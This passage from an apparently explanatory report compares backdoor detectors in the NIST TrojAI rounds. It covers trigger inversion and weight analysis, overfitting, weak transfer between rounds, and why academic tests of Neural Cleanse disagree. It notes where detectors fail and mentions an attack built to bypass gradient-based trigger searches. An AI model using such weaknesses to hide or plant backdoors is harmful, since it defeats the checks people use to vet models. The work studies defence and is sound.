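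The gap to the Indiana team is far too large for that. All three teams had the same training models and faced the same hidden ones, so using trigger inversion doesn't guarantee a good detector. Indiana's cross-entropy of 6.19 in round 2 is about nine times what a constant prediction of 0.5 would score, although its AUC was better than chance. The detector must have been confidently wrong about many models. The same team did very well in a 2021 round on text classifiers, where its AUC was 0.95 and Purdue's was 0.94.

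The main alternative to trigger inversion in the competitions was weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. It is much faster and works best on small models when the defender has similar models for comparison, but it is much less effective on large, complex networks.

Reese and colleagues judged trigger inversion to be arguably the most successful approach, and results from the image and text rounds support this well. For some other rounds, they apply the term loosely. Their list includes AUCs of 1.00 for SRI in two rounds on agents trained by reinforcement learning, but the method SRI describes for such agents measures how strongly their decisions react to small changes in the input and doesn't reconstruct a trigger.

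### Overfitting and transfer between rounds

A detector can do well on one set of models because it has adapted to their peculiarities. NIST tested for this by checking whether detectors did worse on hidden models than on the training models of the same round, and whether they still worked on models from other rounds.

NIST ran the detectors submitted in round 4 on the training models and on two hidden sets, test and holdout. The first submission from the team that included Purdue did badly on all three. The team's next three did very well on the training models but poorly on both hidden sets, a clear sign of overfitting, which was the typical problem. Its fifth did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and was the version that reached the programme's target for the round. One of SRI's detectors also got better on the hidden models and worse on the training models in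 its last submission.

Many detectors did somewhat better on the training models than on the hidden ones, but scores were not noticeably better on the test models than on the holdout models. The teams had therefore not fitted their detectors to the secret test set through repeated submissions, and the AUCs in the table are probably fair estimates for models of the same kind.

Transfer to other rounds was much weaker. NIST compared detectors from rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models from all three:

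- Detectors from round 2 that did well on their own round worked only a little on round 3. On round 4, Purdue's team did poorly and SRI did slightly better.
- In round 3, several of Purdue's entries also handled round 2 well, but none worked well on round 4. A team led by the chip designer ARM did well on round 3 only.
- In round 4, Purdue's team had entries that also did well on round 2 and reasonably on round 3. SRI's detectors did well on round 4 but not on the two earlier rounds.

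Purdue's detectors therefore became more general over time, probably in part because the team had seen more kinds of model. But these three rounds all used artificial traffic signs, and the changes between them were modest compared with a move to faces or medical images. NIST introduced adversarial training in round 3, and all the backdoors in round 4 were source-specific, yet changes of this size were enough to make most detectors unreliable.

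NIST used cross-entropy to measure how well detectors transferred to new rounds, which may somewhat overstate their failures. A detector could still rank infected models above clean ones but score poorly because its probabilities were no longer calibrated. That would still be a problem for users, because a threshold chosen on the old models would misclassify new ones.

Reese and colleagues report that a technique for images often failed on text, and that teams had to adapt it extensively even when the basic idea stayed the same. They also say that trigger inversion often needs careful tuning before it returns a meaningful pattern.

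### Why the results differ

Good detectors based on trigger inversion had AUCs around 0.9 in the TrojAI rounds, while Neural Cleanse often failed on a simple white square trigger in the academic tests. Better methods explain part of this gap, since Neural Cleanse did poorly on TrojAI models in the papers that introduced K-Arm and the topological method. The rest comes from differences between the tests.

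The TrojAI teams could tune their detectors on models much like the hidden ones. In each of the first four rounds, NIST published at least 1,000 labelled models, enough to choose thresholds or train a classifier on the search results. The detector by Hu and colleagues lost most of its advantage without such a classifier. The academic studies, by contrast, mostly applied Neural Cleanse with its standard threshold of 2 to networks it had never been adjusted for. A company that buys one unfamiliar model is in a similar position. NIST recognised the problem and published fewer training models in later rounds, in some cases only one clean and one infected.

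The teams also knew that every trigger would be either a polygon or a photographic filter, so they could write a separate search for each family and ignore everything else. The hidden models contained new polygons and filter settings, but no new families. *TrojanZoo* covered a wider range of attacks, including two designed to evade defences, and Neural Cleanse missed one of those two. One of the TrojAI teams developed an attack that bypasses gradient-based trigger searches, so the competition results don't apply to an attacker who knows the detector.

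Changes in architecture affect the comparison in a similar way. A TrojAI team could use the training models to see how its search behaved on each type of network and correct the settings where it went wrong. The studies by Qiu, Ma and colleagues and by Raj and colleagues took a method developed on older convolutional networks and applied it to much deeper networks or transformers. The failures they found show that the usual settings don't transfer reliably, but neither study tested whether new settings would have fixed them.

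Differences in code may also explain some of the disagreement. Qiu, Ma and colleagues worked from the original code, Raj and colleagues rewrote it, and Pandey and Ye used a simpler rule for the size penalty. The results are most consistent for ResNet-18 with a small fixed trigger. Both Raj and colleagues and Pandey and Ye found the backdoor in uncompressed models on both datasets. Neither group published clean-model results with these four detections, so the agreement doesn't establish how often Neural Cleanse would wrongly flag a clean ResNet-18.
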